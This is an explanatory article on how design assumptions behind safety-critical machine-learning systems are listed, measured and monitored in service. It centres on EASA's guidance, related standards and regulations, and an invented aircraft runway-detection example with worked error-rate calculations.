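# Design assumptions in safety-critical machine learning: how they are listed, measured and checked in service

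## What a design assumption is and why it needs checking in service

A design assumption is a statement about a system, its users or its surroundings that the system's safety argument relies on and that could turn out to be false in service. Engineers have always worked with assumptions, since nobody can prove everything about an aircraft or a pacemaker before people depend on it. For example, they assume that pilots will react to a warning within a few seconds, or that mechanics will replace a part on schedule. Safety arguments for machine learning rely on more of these assumptions because a machine-learning program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its developers therefore learn how it behaves largely by testing it, and a test shows only how it behaves under the test conditions.

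Government Project Delivery's *Glossary*, a British government reference for project management, defines an assumption as "an unknown that is taken as being a fact" and adds that it could change later. *How to Manage Assumptions in Aircraft System Development* (Balashova, 2023) quotes the definition in ARP4754A, an industry guideline for developing aircraft systems, which describes assumptions as "statements, principles, and/or premises offered without proof". Design assumptions are one of the guideline's four classes and cover matters such as crew response times, data exchange between systems and the reliability of parts. Assumptions about traffic and operating procedures belong to a separate operational class, and the other two classes cover repair and installation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "design assumption" more broadly in its March 2024 guidance on machine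 learning, where the typical example concerns operating conditions. The broad sense suits learned components better because their reliability depends heavily on those conditions.

### A camera that finds the runway

In an invented example, an airline flies 20,000 approaches a year (an approach is the last stretch of flight before landing). A camera in each aircraft's nose films the ground ahead, a neural network marks the four corners of the runway in each image, and a cockpit display shows the crew whether they are on the right path. The crew flies the aircraft and can disregard the display.

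The ML component is the part of the system that contains the trained model and its input and output processing. Here, it consists of the network and the software that crops the image beforehand and turns the corners into a position afterwards. EASA calls it the AI/ML constituent. The camera, the display and the crew are outside it.

The operational design domain (ODD) of the component is the stated set of conditions under which its developers mean it to work. For the invented system these are daylight, a paved runway with painted markings and visibility of at least 3 kilometres. Under EASA's definition, an ODD gives the range of each operating parameter and also its distribution, meaning how often each value occurs, and it accounts for parameters that depend on one another. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2026 paper from the German Aerospace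 Center, proposes a tabular language for writing ODDs because developers have no further guidance on how to do it.

In the invented example, haze means visibility between 3 and 8 kilometres, which is inside the limits. The share of the fleet's approaches that take place in haze is a question of distribution, and the developers wrote down the assumption that it is at most 5 percent.

Suppose the component misplaces the runway badly, without warning the crew, in 1 of every 10,000 approaches in clear air and 20 of every 10,000 in haze. If *h* is the share of approaches in haze, the overall error rate is (1 − *h*) × 0.0001 + *h* × 0.002. Suppose the airline then opens routes to cities with long hazy winters, and *h* rises from 5 to 20 percent.

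| Share of approaches in haze (invented) | Expected errors in clear air | Expected errors in haze | Expected errors per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1.9 in 19,000 approaches | 2.0 in 1,000 approaches | 3.9 |
| 20 percent | 1.6 in 16,000 approaches | 8.0 in 4,000 approaches | 9.6 |

The number of errors more than doubles, although the model has not changed and performs in each kind of weather as it did in testing. The increase would be easy to miss. Every hazy approach is within the limits of the ODD, so a monitor that looks for conditions outside those limits raises no alarm. Errors across the whole fleet rise from about one every three months to a little under one a month, and a crew that sees the real runway a few seconds later will probably correct the path and not give the error further thought. Unless someone counts hazy approaches, the assumption could stay false for years.

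### Requirements, hazards and test results

A requirement is something the developer must fulfil. "The component shall mark each corner to within a stated distance" is a requirement, and if the component does not meet it, the developer has more work to do. "At most 5 percent of approaches take place in haze" is an assumption, which the developer cannot fulfil because it controls neither the airline's routes nor the weather. EASA's list of safety-assessment tasks has one item for deriving safety requirements and another for defining and validating assumptions. A developer can meet every requirement and still have an unsafe system if an assumption behind the requirements was false.

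What counts as an assumption can change during development. Balashova describes engineers who assume a design detail that their colleagues have not yet settled, then delete the assumption once the system description supplies the detail. Developers can also replace an assumption with a requirement. In the invented example, they could require the system to blank the display in haze. The share of hazy approaches would then affect the system's usefulness but hardly its safety. However, the developers would now be assuming that the system can recognise haze, which is a substantial assumption. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the American science academies, points out that a detector that itself relies on machine learning will also make errors.

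A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm, such as guidance that steers the crew towards a point beside the runway. The hazard exists whether or not the haze assumption holds, but the assumption affects how often it arises. That frequency matters because safety risk, as the National Academies define it, depends on both how often harm occurs and how severe it is. Regulators therefore set a safety objective, the highest acceptable probability of a harmful failure, which falls as the severity rises. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the American aviation regulator's guidance for large aeroplanes, is based on the same relation.

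Test results record what happened. Testers run the invented system on recorded approaches and compare its output with the ground truth (the correct answer), which here is the surveyed position of the runway corners. If they count two errors in 10,000 approaches, that count will still be correct in ten years, provided the survey was right, but the inference that next year's approaches will go the same way may be wrong.

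Developers present all of this in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The National Academies observe that the case succeeds only if the system operates in environments similar to those its designers considered. That similarity is itself an assumption, and much of what follows about learned components concerns how hard it is to define precisely.

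### Why learned components depend more on assumptions

EASA explains that in a conventional safety assessment, engineers treat only hardware failures as random. They do not quantify the reliability of the software itself. They rely on development assurance, a disciplined process of specification, review and testing, to reduce the risk of a harmful error to a level that gives them adequate confidence. For the digital part of a system, the probability calculation therefore includes only the reliability of the inputs and of the hardware that runs the code.

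Conventional systems also depend on assumptions, and their numbers are not exact. EASA acknowledges that failure-rate data for ordinary components are often imprecise, and existing guidance is to allow for this conservatively. On Congress's instruction, the FAA's 2024 guidance emphasizes documenting how quickly pilots respond to failures. An assumption about pilots' reactions would belong in the safety case for the hypothetical runway display even if a programmer had written all its code by hand.

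The safety argument for a learned component, though, includes a statistical error rate where the argument for conventional software had no number. EASA wants developers to choose metrics that let them conservatively estimate the probability of each relevant failure mode. It also concedes that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs further investigation. The table above illustrates the difficulty. The invented component has a different error rate for each kind of weather, so any overall rate depends on an assumed mix of weather.

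Part of the problem is that nobody writes a full specification of what the model should do. EASA (2026), in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, notes that the performance of data-driven systems depends heavily on training and operational data, and that engineers may be unable to describe the systems' behaviour fully by breaking system requirements down into requirements for each part. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, a 2025 paper in the German Aerospace Center's collection, goes further and calls a certification framework built on requirements unsuitable for such systems. The National Academies regard the data as the specification, but an incomplete one, since nobody can collect every possible image. Safety then depends on a kind of smoothness, in which an input that falls between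 two training examples produces an output between their two answers. This is hard to achieve for some algorithms, and for camera images it is hard even to define, because almost every image is far from every other when the distance is measured pixel by pixel.

Test results also travel badly. EASA defines generalisation as the ability to perform well on unseen data, but only on unseen data from the same distribution as the training set. One approach it suggests starts from the error that developers measure on their own data, the in-sample error *E*<sub>in</sub>. They add a margin for the generalisation gap, the amount by which the error may be worse on new data, and so estimate the out-of-sample error in operation:

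*E*<sub>out</sub> ≤ *E*<sub>in</sub> + generalisation gap

EASA cautions that these quantities are averages. At 5 percent haze, the invented system averages about two errors per 10,000 approaches, but this average does not show the twentyfold difference in error rate between clear and hazy air. The National Academies raise a more basic objection, that statistical guarantees of this type rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

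Design assumptions usually break because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a component receives in service and the data its developers used for training and testing. The National Academies distinguish three causes. The training data may have covered part of the ODD poorly, or they may have come from a simulator that does not match reality. The mix of situations may also change, so that rare cases, on which learned models tend to do worse, become common. Their example is a medical imaging system that developers train at a university hospital and then install at a hospital with very different patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. The invented airline's hazy winters are another example.

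A network can give a wrong answer even when nothing has broken. EASA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a component can no longer function as intended. A network that mistakes the edge of a taxiway for the edge of a runway in haze has not failed in this sense. The processor is sound, the code is unchanged, and a mechanic who inspects the unit afterwards will find nothing to repair. In the car industry, the standard ISO 21448 covers this kind of problem, where a system operates as intended but meets a situation beyond its abilities.

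Designers cannot expect to eliminate such errors through training. The National Academies compare an error rate of 5 percent on ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition test, with the failure rates below one in a billion that existing standards make possible for critical subsystems. The comparison is loose, since a mislabelled picture differs from a failed subsystem and image recognition keeps improving, but the gap is so wide that the committee considers it essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone. Something outside the model, such as a second sensor, a consistency check or the crew, therefore has to catch its errors. Each safeguard brings an assumption with it. Two networks that learned from the same images may both make errors in the same haze, so EASA wants developers to check that supposedly independent items do not make correlated errors. As for the crew, EASA warns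 that people may trust a system's output too much or too little.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

EASA divides the sources of a model's uncertainty into epistemic and aleatory. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. The training data may not cover the whole ODD adequately, or the description of the ODD may need refinement. If a solar farm beside an airport reflects light into the camera of the invented system, and no ODD parameter covers reflections, the approach will appear to be inside the ODD when it should count as outside. EASA calls such a case a novelty. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in the data from sensor noise, data collection errors or wrong labels.

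Developers can reduce epistemic uncertainty by adding suitable data to the training set, but some aleatory uncertainty will remain whatever data they add. EASA therefore deals with epistemic uncertainty through its rules for the training process. It wants developers to reduce aleatory uncertainty as far as practicable, assess the remainder at the level of the whole system and allow for it without compromising safety.

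Haze involves both kinds of uncertainty. If the hypothetical developers had few hazy images, collecting more would help. If the error rate in haze fell from 20 to 10 per 10,000, the expected number of errors across the fleet at 20 percent haze would fall from 9.6 to 5.6 a year. But haze also removes contrast before the light reaches the lens, and more training images can't restore it. A better model therefore makes the haze assumption less important, but not unnecessary. The aleatory part also depends on assumptions, such as that cameras in service are no noisier than the ones in the tests. A scratched lens cover would be enough to make that assumption false.

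### Why approval is not the end of it

Under ARP4754A, as Balashova describes it, engineers must validate assumptions as rigorously as requirements, with an independent reviewer to challenge them. In the workflow she recommends, each assumption starts as "open" and becomes "closed" once the evidence is on file, and none may remain unvalidated in the final safety assessment. It is reasonable to close an assumption that two independent circuits power an instrument, because the wiring will mostly stay as it is. But the evidence for the haze assumption would be weather records and a route plan, which together are only a forecast, since an airline can change its routes in a season.

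This is the reason for what EASA calls continuous safety assessment, which means re-examining an approved system's safety with data from service. EASA asks developers to prepare for it before the system enters use. Developers first find an assumption and enter it in a controlled list. They choose a metric for it, a quantity they can compute from recorded data, such as the share of approaches in haze, and arrange for the fleet to record that data. They then set both a target value and a threshold at which someone must act, and choose the evaluation period over which they compute the metric. People who did not make these choices check them. If the metric crosses the threshold in service, the developer and the airline have to respond, perhaps by restricting the system's use while they find out why.

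## What regulators and standards require

Most of the steps just described come from two objectives in EASA's March 2024 guidance, Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on AI. The guidance covers machine-learning systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA uses "objective" to mean a result that the applicant (the company asking for approval) should achieve. For many objectives, it also gives "anticipated means of compliance", which are methods an applicant could use while no formal rule exists.

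### Objectives SA-02 and SA-03

Under Objective SA-02, the applicant should identify which data the system needs to record for the continuous safety assessment. EASA intends the data for monitoring events in service, to detect problems or worsening trends that could erode the safety margin. It also intends the data for showing that design assumptions hold, typically those about the ODD, so that analysts can look for distribution shift. EASA also wants safeguards for the integrity of the data.

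These purposes call for different recordings. In the invented runway system, a log of the approaches on which the crew rejected the guidance would help engineers find problems, but it would not show what share of all approaches were flown in haze. To measure that share, aircraft would have to record the visibility on every approach across 20,000 flights, including those on which nothing went wrong. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer), a comparison of European and American policy by engineers from the aviation industry, mentions accident investigation as another use of the recordings. An investigator would want the camera images from one flight.

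Under Objective SA-03, the applicant prepares for that assessment by choosing metrics, each with a target value, a threshold and an evaluation period, to "guarantee" that the design assumptions are true. "Guarantee" is too strong, because a metric cannot stop an airline from flying to hazy cities. It can show that an assumption has become false, but only after enough flights to distinguish a real change from a bad month.

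For aircraft, EASA suggests that applicants meet SA-03 through candidate certification maintenance requirements, an existing process that leads to mandatory checks at set intervals. For other fields, such as air traffic management and aerodromes, it says only that specific guidance still has to be developed. EASA also says that the data applicants gather should cover accidents and incidents, including near misses, and should make it possible to detect worsening trends, find the root cause and trigger corrective action.

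EASA expects some form of continuous safety assessment in every field it regulates, from airworthiness to pilot training, except, for now, environmental protection. In training, it also wants a period of overlap when an organisation adopts an AI-based system, so that the organisation can confirm it performs safely and appropriately.

### What EASA leaves to the developer

The conditions for meeting SA-03 include "the definition of target values, thresholds and evaluation periods", which repeats the objective without explaining how to meet it. The objective is meant to check the premises of the safety argument, but the conditions never mention design assumptions. They cover accidents, incidents and declining performance, which are signs that something has already gone wrong.

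Two developers could therefore follow the same text and give passengers very different levels of protection. Suppose one developer of the invented runway system decides to act when more than 6 percent of a month's approaches take place in haze, and another when the share for a whole year exceeds 15 percent. Both have defined a metric, a threshold and an evaluation period. But at 15 percent haze the fleet would have an expected 7.7 serious errors a year, about twice the 3.9 in the original safety argument, and the second developer would still have no duty to respond.

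EASA suggests one calculation. The developer can repeat the analysis from the initial safety assessment with data from service, then check whether the system still meets its safety objectives. This is easy for haze, where the developer replaces the assumed 5 percent with the observed share and recomputes the error rate. The method works less well for an assumption that never had a number, such as the assumption that crews will notice when the guidance is wrong, because the initial analysis contains no figure to update.

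SA-02 and SA-03 also do not specify who should check the developer's choices. A developer has a commercial reason to prefer a loose threshold, because a tight one triggers more alarms and interrupts its customers more often. EASA wants developers to validate assumptions before approval, but that does not include judging whether an alarm in service would come soon enough.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, similarly criticises the limited guidance on how to translate operational assumptions about a whole system into assurance work on the model. EASA acknowledges that the subject is young. It expects best practices to emerge from experience in service and plans to write further objectives and means of compliance as this happens. But the first approved systems have to supply that experience, so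 their developers will have little precedent for choosing thresholds.

### Which systems EASA would accept at first

To limit the consequences of this inexperience, EASA will initially accept only ML components that contain no items of software or electronics at assurance level A or B. Aviation engineers give each item a level from A to E, based on how severe the effects of an error could be. Level A is for errors that could contribute to a catastrophic accident, and level B is for the next most severe category. EASA likewise excludes the highest levels for ground systems in air traffic management, which have their own scales.

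EASA also does not allow engineers to avoid these limits by reducing the assurance levels of items inside an ML component. In conventional design, they can sometimes assign a lower level to each of two independent items that back each other up. Different ML components in one system may still have different levels. EASA says it is cautious because there is little operational experience with its guidance and because some of the hardest objectives still lack means of compliance for the most critical uses. It intends to revisit the limits later.

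These limits make some design assumptions more important. Suppose an undetected error in the hypothetical runway display could seriously reduce the safety margin. The display might then need level B, in which case EASA would not accept it. The developers could argue that level C is enough because the crew will see the real runway in time and correct the path. EASA's willingness to consider the system would then depend on an assumption about how crews behave.

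### How guidance becomes an obligation

The Concept Paper is not binding by itself. EASA states that it is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance" and that following it does not ensure approval. However, EASA can apply its contents to a particular project. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it does this through special conditions and certification review items. Special conditions are extra requirements for a product with features that the existing rules did not foresee. In certification review items, EASA and the applicant settle how to handle a new or difficult point. Once a special condition is part of the basis for an approval, the applicant has to satisfy it. SA-03 could therefore become mandatory for one manufacturer while it remains advice for the rest.

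Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that several manufacturers had already applied on this basis and expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Aviation Week's headline on Dubois, *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, also suggested that they were near. EASA's September 2026 conference paper lists its recent work on AI but mentions no such approval, so it is unclear whether any was granted and what the manufacturer would have to monitor.

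In the United States, the FAA prefers to learn from individual applications and records its agreements with applicants in documents called issue papers. Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, proposed a small neural network that recommends an efficient cruising altitude to the pilot. The company deliberately chose a function at level D, where an error has only minor effects, and the FAA approved an issue paper on how to show that the network complies with existing rules.

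To begin the process, Collins described the network and its ODD, the training data and procedure, and the test results. All three concern the component before it enters service. Relying on such evidence may be proportionate for altitude advice that a pilot can ignore with little consequence. It would be a weak precedent for the hypothetical runway display, where a wrong answer matters more and the mix of weather can change within a season.

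### The later EASA texts

EASA has since started to turn the guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft for public comment. The NPA contains what EASA describes as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, which respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. It is part of rulemaking task RMT.0742. The affected parties listed in EASA's terms of reference include aircraft designers, airlines, air traffic controllers, training schools and ground handlers.

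Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, quotes EASA as saying that the proposal would require organisations to "define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations, and maintain traceable records" in service. The indicators correspond to the metrics in SA-03, and the records to the data in SA-02. Detecting a deviation also requires a value to compare the indicator with, so thresholds are at least implied. But EASA's comments in the article do not mention evaluation periods or design assumptions, and performance indicators alone would be a narrower requirement than SA-03. In the invented example, a developer could track the network's accuracy in each kind of weather, find it unchanged, and miss the growing share of haze.

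EASA told Halldale that the proposal would also rule out continuous learning during operation in certified environments. Developers would train new versions offline and introduce them through a documented change process. Keeping the model fixed between updates makes the metrics easier to interpret, because if results get worse, the cause must lie outside the model, such as in the weather, the cameras or the way crews use the system. If the model kept learning in flight, analysts would also have to check whether its own changes were responsible.

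The draft may also change which systems can qualify. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a drone-regulation site, the draft excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and uses assurance levels AL2 to AL6 for the rest. If so, it might admit some systems that EASA would not initially have accepted under Issue 02. This comparison is tentative because the same label can mean different severities on different scales. In remarks to Halldale, EASA confirmed only that the draft initially limits criticality.

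The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that organisations should monitor AI components as continuously as any other safety-critical system. It also wants data that pilots generate to be protected from punitive or commercial use, and collective consent for any use. To test SA-02, the assumption that crews catch errors, the invented airline would have to record how quickly each crew reacted to wrong guidance, and pilots might fear that their employer would use the same recording to judge them.

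On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August and described the draft as the last Concept Paper planned under its current AI roadmap. The draft extends the guidance to more techniques, including reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules and knowledge), and to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. Removing the human from the cockpit would remove a common safeguard, and more of the safety argument would depend on assumptions about the machine and its surroundings. EASA still labels this version "proposed" on its consultation page.

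mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of the draft, describes a "continuous risk assessment" that goes on long after a system enters service. It also reports that EASA treats the ODD as a substitute for traceability. Engineers can trace the behaviour of ordinary software to a written requirement. With a learned model, they can instead show that an output occurred within the conditions for which they designed the model. This gives the ODD a heavier job than before, and boundaries alone may not be enough for it, since a growing share of haze can undermine the safety argument without crossing them.

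The post also describes the draft's idea of "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real data while people work without relying on it. This could help developers check assumptions earlier. The invented airline could carry the runway camera for a winter with the cockpit display switched off, then compare the actual share of haze with the assumed 5 percent. The trial would not show how crews respond to the display, because they would not see it.

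EASA told Halldale that a second NPA would connect the general framework to the existing rules for each field of aviation. It is meant to tie the general specifications to particular duties, such as those of an aircraft manufacturer or an airline. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the first NPA as only the opening step of the rulemaking task, and 120magl says the second is planned for 2026, but EASA's September 2026 conference paper lists only the first. Issue 02 remains guidance, while NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 are drafts.

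In the conference paper, EASA suggests that, in the meantime, authorities have applicants describe their monitoring after deployment before anyone discusses a detailed route to approval. Authorities should ask how an organisation would detect and manage declining performance, data drift, misuse and unexpected behaviour. EASA lists assumptions among the things that users and authorities need to understand, and it asks which evidence an authority can review directly and which may need independent assessment. These are questions for discussion, and an applicant's answers would not have to include a threshold.

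### Duties that already bind

Some monitoring duties apply whatever happens to the AI proposals. Part 21, the European rules for certifying aircraft designs, requires companies with approved designs to collect and analyse data from service, and to report and investigate potentially unsafe conditions. EASA can then order corrective action. If crews reported that the invented display had guided them towards the grass, its manufacturer would have to find out why. But this process begins with signs of danger, and none of the steps EASA lists for it includes checking whether the assumptions behind the design are still true.

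Air traffic service providers have a duty closer to SA-03. When they change their functional system (the people, procedures and equipment that deliver the service), Regulation (EU) 2017/373 requires their safety assessment to specify monitoring criteria that will show whether the service continues to meet its safety criteria after the change. Providers of supporting services, such as navigation signals, must set criteria to show that the service continues to behave only as specified in a specified context. EASA treats this monitoring as air traffic management's equivalent of continuous safety assessment.

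The regulation is binding and SA-03 is not, but the monitoring duty for air traffic services covers the safety of the result, while SA-03 covers the assumptions behind it, which can give an earlier warning. If the invented fleet makes 5,000 approaches every three months and haze is spread evenly over the year, a rise in the share of haze from 5 to 20 percent increases the number of hazy approaches per quarter from 250 to 1,000, which is too large a rise to be chance. The expected number of serious errors per quarter rises only from about 1.0 to 2.4. Even at the old rate, two or more errors would occur by chance in about 25 percent of quarters, so seeing two in one quarter would be weak evidence that the rate had risen.

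A monitoring criterion based on results can reveal dangers that the listed assumptions don't cover, so a careful air traffic service provider would monitor both results and assumptions.

### Vehicles, medical devices and the AI Act

For road vehicles, the main texts are voluntary standards. ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in vehicles. Under clause 14, on measures during operation, developers plan how they will collect data from the field and periodically re-examine the assurance argument, the standard's counterpart to a safety case. This is close to EASA's continuous safety assessment, though the standard leaves the limits to the developer.

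UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is built around the safety case. Developers must state the assumptions the case relies on and define safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are metrics that provide evidence about safety during development and in service. An independent assessor must also evaluate the case. The standard covers products as different as delivery robots and heavy trucks, so it does not set a single acceptable crash rate or measurement period.

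In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance in January 2025 on the whole life cycle of devices that use AI. Like other FDA guidance, it consists of recommendations. It encourages manufacturers to describe how they will monitor a device's performance after release, detect changes and respond to them. *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (Law, 2025) reports that the agency then asked the public for practical strategies to detect, assess and reduce changes in performance, with comments due by 1 December 2025. The request also covered best practices and methods for evaluating devices in real-world settings (TechNation, 2025). Because the FDA is still asking which methods work, it is unlikely to prescribe thresholds soon.

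The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which national regulators coordinate their policies, published principles for machine learning in medical devices in January 2025. The principles call for developers to monitor the performance of deployed models and manage the risks of retraining them, but do not specify which metrics to use.

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to have a plan for monitoring it after sale. The provider must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The article sets no numerical threshold and does not require a list of design assumptions.

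The date by which providers must comply has been in dispute. The Act adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 for most of its provisions and 2 August 2027 for high-risk AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to no later than December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in those products, citing delays in appointing national authorities and assessment bodies and a lack of harmonised standards. The 2024 timetable is no longer reliable, so anyone who needs the date for a particular product should check the amended law.

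The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' guide *Aerospace industry why are product conformity regimes relevant to high-risk AI systems* explains that many AI systems in aircraft are likely to count as high-risk under the Act because aircraft need type certification, the official approval of a design. But Article 2 exempts such products from most of the Act's direct duties, including Article 72, and leaves them to aviation law. Article 108 instead requires the Commission to take the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 into account when it writes certain aviation rules, and those requirements do not include Article 72.

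Some of its content could still affect aviation indirectly. Section 2's requirements on risk management and record-keeping both refer to data from post-market monitoring. A rule-writer who took these requirements seriously would need a way to gather comparable data from aircraft in service, and SA-02 and SA-03 are obvious candidates.

The table compares what the main texts require of a developer or service provider. For the EASA objectives, Regulation 2017/373 and Article 72, it covers only the monitoring provisions, and other parts of the same texts add further checks.

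| Text | Status | List of assumptions | Metric | Number | Period | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA SA-02 and SA-03 | Guidance | Implied | Yes | Developer chooses target value and threshold | Developer chooses | Not stated |
| Regulation 2017/373, air traffic services | Binding | Not stated | Monitoring criteria | Provider chooses | Not stated | Not stated |
| ISO/PAS 8800, clause 14 | Voluntary standard | In the assurance argument | Data from the field | Developer chooses | Periodic, length left open | Through the wider vehicle safety process |
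| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | In the safety case | SPIs | Developer chooses | Developer chooses | Yes, of the safety case |
| FDA draft guidance, 2025 | Recommendation | Not as a separate list | In the monitoring plan | Manufacturer chooses | Manufacturer chooses | FDA reviews the submission |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Binding where it applies | Not stated | Performance data | None | Lifetime of the system | Not stated |

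SA-03 is the most explicit about the period, and UL 4600 is the most explicit about independent assessment. A developer of the invented runway system could sensibly combine the two, but would still have to choose every number itself. Neither text would help if the developer had never written down that the safety argument depends on the amount of haze.

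## Finding the assumptions and keeping the list

The assumption list is the controlled record of all design assumptions. Most entries come from work that developers have to do anyway. At each stage, they can ask which of their inputs are measurements and which are assumptions.

### From hazard analysis to the ODD

In a hazard analysis, engineers work out how a failure could lead to harm and how rare that failure must be. This usually requires facts about the world that nobody has yet. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS, a procedure for building the safety case of an ML component, and uses the example of a car that must recognise stop signs. In the example, the component must detect a sign in 95 percent of video frames once the car is within 80 metres. That distance depends on assumptions about the car's top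 speed and its braking on a bad road. With gentle braking of 3 metres per second squared, a car needs about 32 metres to stop from 50 km/h but about 104 metres from 90 km/h, so 80 metres would be enough only for the slower car.

In the invented runway system, the developers multiply how often the displayed position is wrong by how often nobody notices the error. They have test data for the first number but little more than a belief about how often pilots notice for the second.

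The ODD is the next source of assumptions. EASA separates it from the "operational domain", which describes the conditions for the whole system. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* traces conditions from the operational domain to the ODD for an experimental collision-avoidance system, in which neural networks compress a large table of advice to pilots. At system level, both aircraft fly between 10,000 and 66,000 feet. The network that recommends climbing or descending needs only the difference in altitude, so its ODD covers relative altitudes of up to 10,000 feet in either direction. The researchers calculate this limit from other values in their tables. If two aircraft each move vertically towards the other at 5,000 feet per minute, they close 10,000 feet in the 60 seconds the system looks ahead. The ODD is too narrow if some aircraft climb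 faster than 5,000 feet per minute.

The runway system's condition "visibility of at least 3 kilometres" also has to be translated, because it is meaningful to a pilot but the network receives only pixels. If the invented camera spreads a 60-degree view over 1,920 pixels, a runway 45 metres wide looks about 27 pixels wide from 3 kilometres away. The ODD therefore needs a minimum apparent width and a minimum contrast. The developers are assuming that these match the visibility limit, but they may not, since a wet runway can have less contrast at 3 kilometres than a dry one.

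Two rows in the collision-avoidance tables are assumptions, although they look like specifications. The pilot's reaction time is set to 0 seconds, as in earlier research, and GPS inaccuracy to "none", because only unusual events such as solar storms cause large errors at those altitudes. Real pilots take time to react, and at the closing speed above, a five-second delay would use up about 830 feet of vertical separation. This simplification is harmless for now because the system is a research prototype, and the researchers were right to write it down so that reviewers can challenge it.

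The researchers found the reaction time by drawing a diagram of everything involved in an encounter and listing the properties of each item. Their existing dataset would not have led them to it, because it described encounters with only four attributes, all of which they already had. Their finished ODD for horizontal advice has 16 attributes, while an earlier one by a research consortium called MLEAP had 6. The earlier ODD did not restrict the type of aircraft, so helicopters could have ended up in the training data. A longer table may still be incomplete, and under the tabular format, developers assume that any attribute they leave out has no effect on the system. The researchers say that developers must validate this assumption too.

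The haze assumption belongs in the column for distributions. In the published tables, that column is blank or contains only the word "constant", because the researchers expected to complete it after collecting the data. This order is risky because a distribution taken from the training data may not match the weather on an airline's routes. The runway developers would do better to write down 5 percent first and then compare both the images and the flights with it. The format also cannot express conditions that depend on each other, such as "haze only when the sun is high", so these need their own entries in the assumption list.

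### Data, tests, equipment and crews

Developers who choose a dataset assume that it is similar enough to what the system will encounter in service. In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany and from a different camera, although the car will drive in Britain. The developers remove the signs that do not exist on British roads and argue that the two cameras perform comparably, which is an assumption. Labels also depend on assumptions. Suppose the runway developers label their images by calculating where the surveyed corners of each runway should appear, given the aircraft's recorded position. If that position was a few metres off, the training labels and the test answers will be wrong in the same way, and the network will pass its tests despite the error.

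Testing adds assumptions about how often each condition occurs. Paterson and colleagues recommend test data that over-represent the difficult cases. This helps developers find weaknesses, but the raw error rate on the test set is then not the error rate in service. To estimate the rate in service, developers weight the error rate in each condition by how often they expect that condition to occur, so the runway developers need their 5 percent figure again. Paterson and colleagues also describe adding artificial fog to images until the detector no longer performs well enough. The result supports a safety argument only if real fog is usually thinner than that and looks like the artificial fog.

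Some assumptions concern the equipment around the model. The car's small onboard computer needs a lighter software library than the one used for training, and this library stores the model's numbers less precisely. Paterson and colleagues therefore repeat the tests on the actual hardware. In the invented aircraft, the weak point is the camera mount. If the camera turns by half a degree, the system will misjudge the position of a runway 3 kilometres away by about 26 metres to one side, more than half the width of a 45-metre-wide runway. Test flights with freshly aligned cameras would not reveal the problem.

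Assumptions about users are the hardest to support with evidence. The runway developers could show wrong positions to crews in a simulator and count how many the crews catch. But a crew that knows it is evaluating a new display probably watches it more closely than a crew that has already used it on hundreds of routine approaches.

### What practitioners report

For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten practitioners for 60 to 90 minutes each about how they deal with these questions. (A runtime monitor is a program that checks a model's inputs or outputs while the model is running.) Eight interviewees worked for five companies, in fields that included cars, telecommunications and industrial cameras, and two were academics who had worked on machine learning in industry. The researchers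 sorted the answers into 17 challenges in six groups.

Six interviewees said they lacked requirements for the variety of data or criteria for when a dataset is complete. One asked, "How much of it (the data) should be in darkness?" Another recalled an agreement to collect data in varying weather and wondered what that meant. Three were uncertain about the design domain. Five had trouble defining metrics for monitors, and five said the safety standards in their companies gave no suitable guidance for developing ML models.

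Four interviewees reported a lack of guidelines for selecting data, and the researchers suggest that people may instead follow "grown habits" that nobody has properly documented. Assumptions are likely to go unnoticed in such habits. If an engineer always discards images with raindrops on the lens, the safety argument depends on dry lenses, and others may not know this. Four interviewees also said they could see only what went into the model and what came out. For one, this was because a supplier would not reveal the details. A company in that position cannot list the assumptions its supplier made.

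*Challenges in Specifying Safety-Critical Systems with AI-Components* (Malleswaran and Dinakaran, 2022), the master's thesis behind the study, also reports a lack of communication and differing ideas of what "runtime" means.

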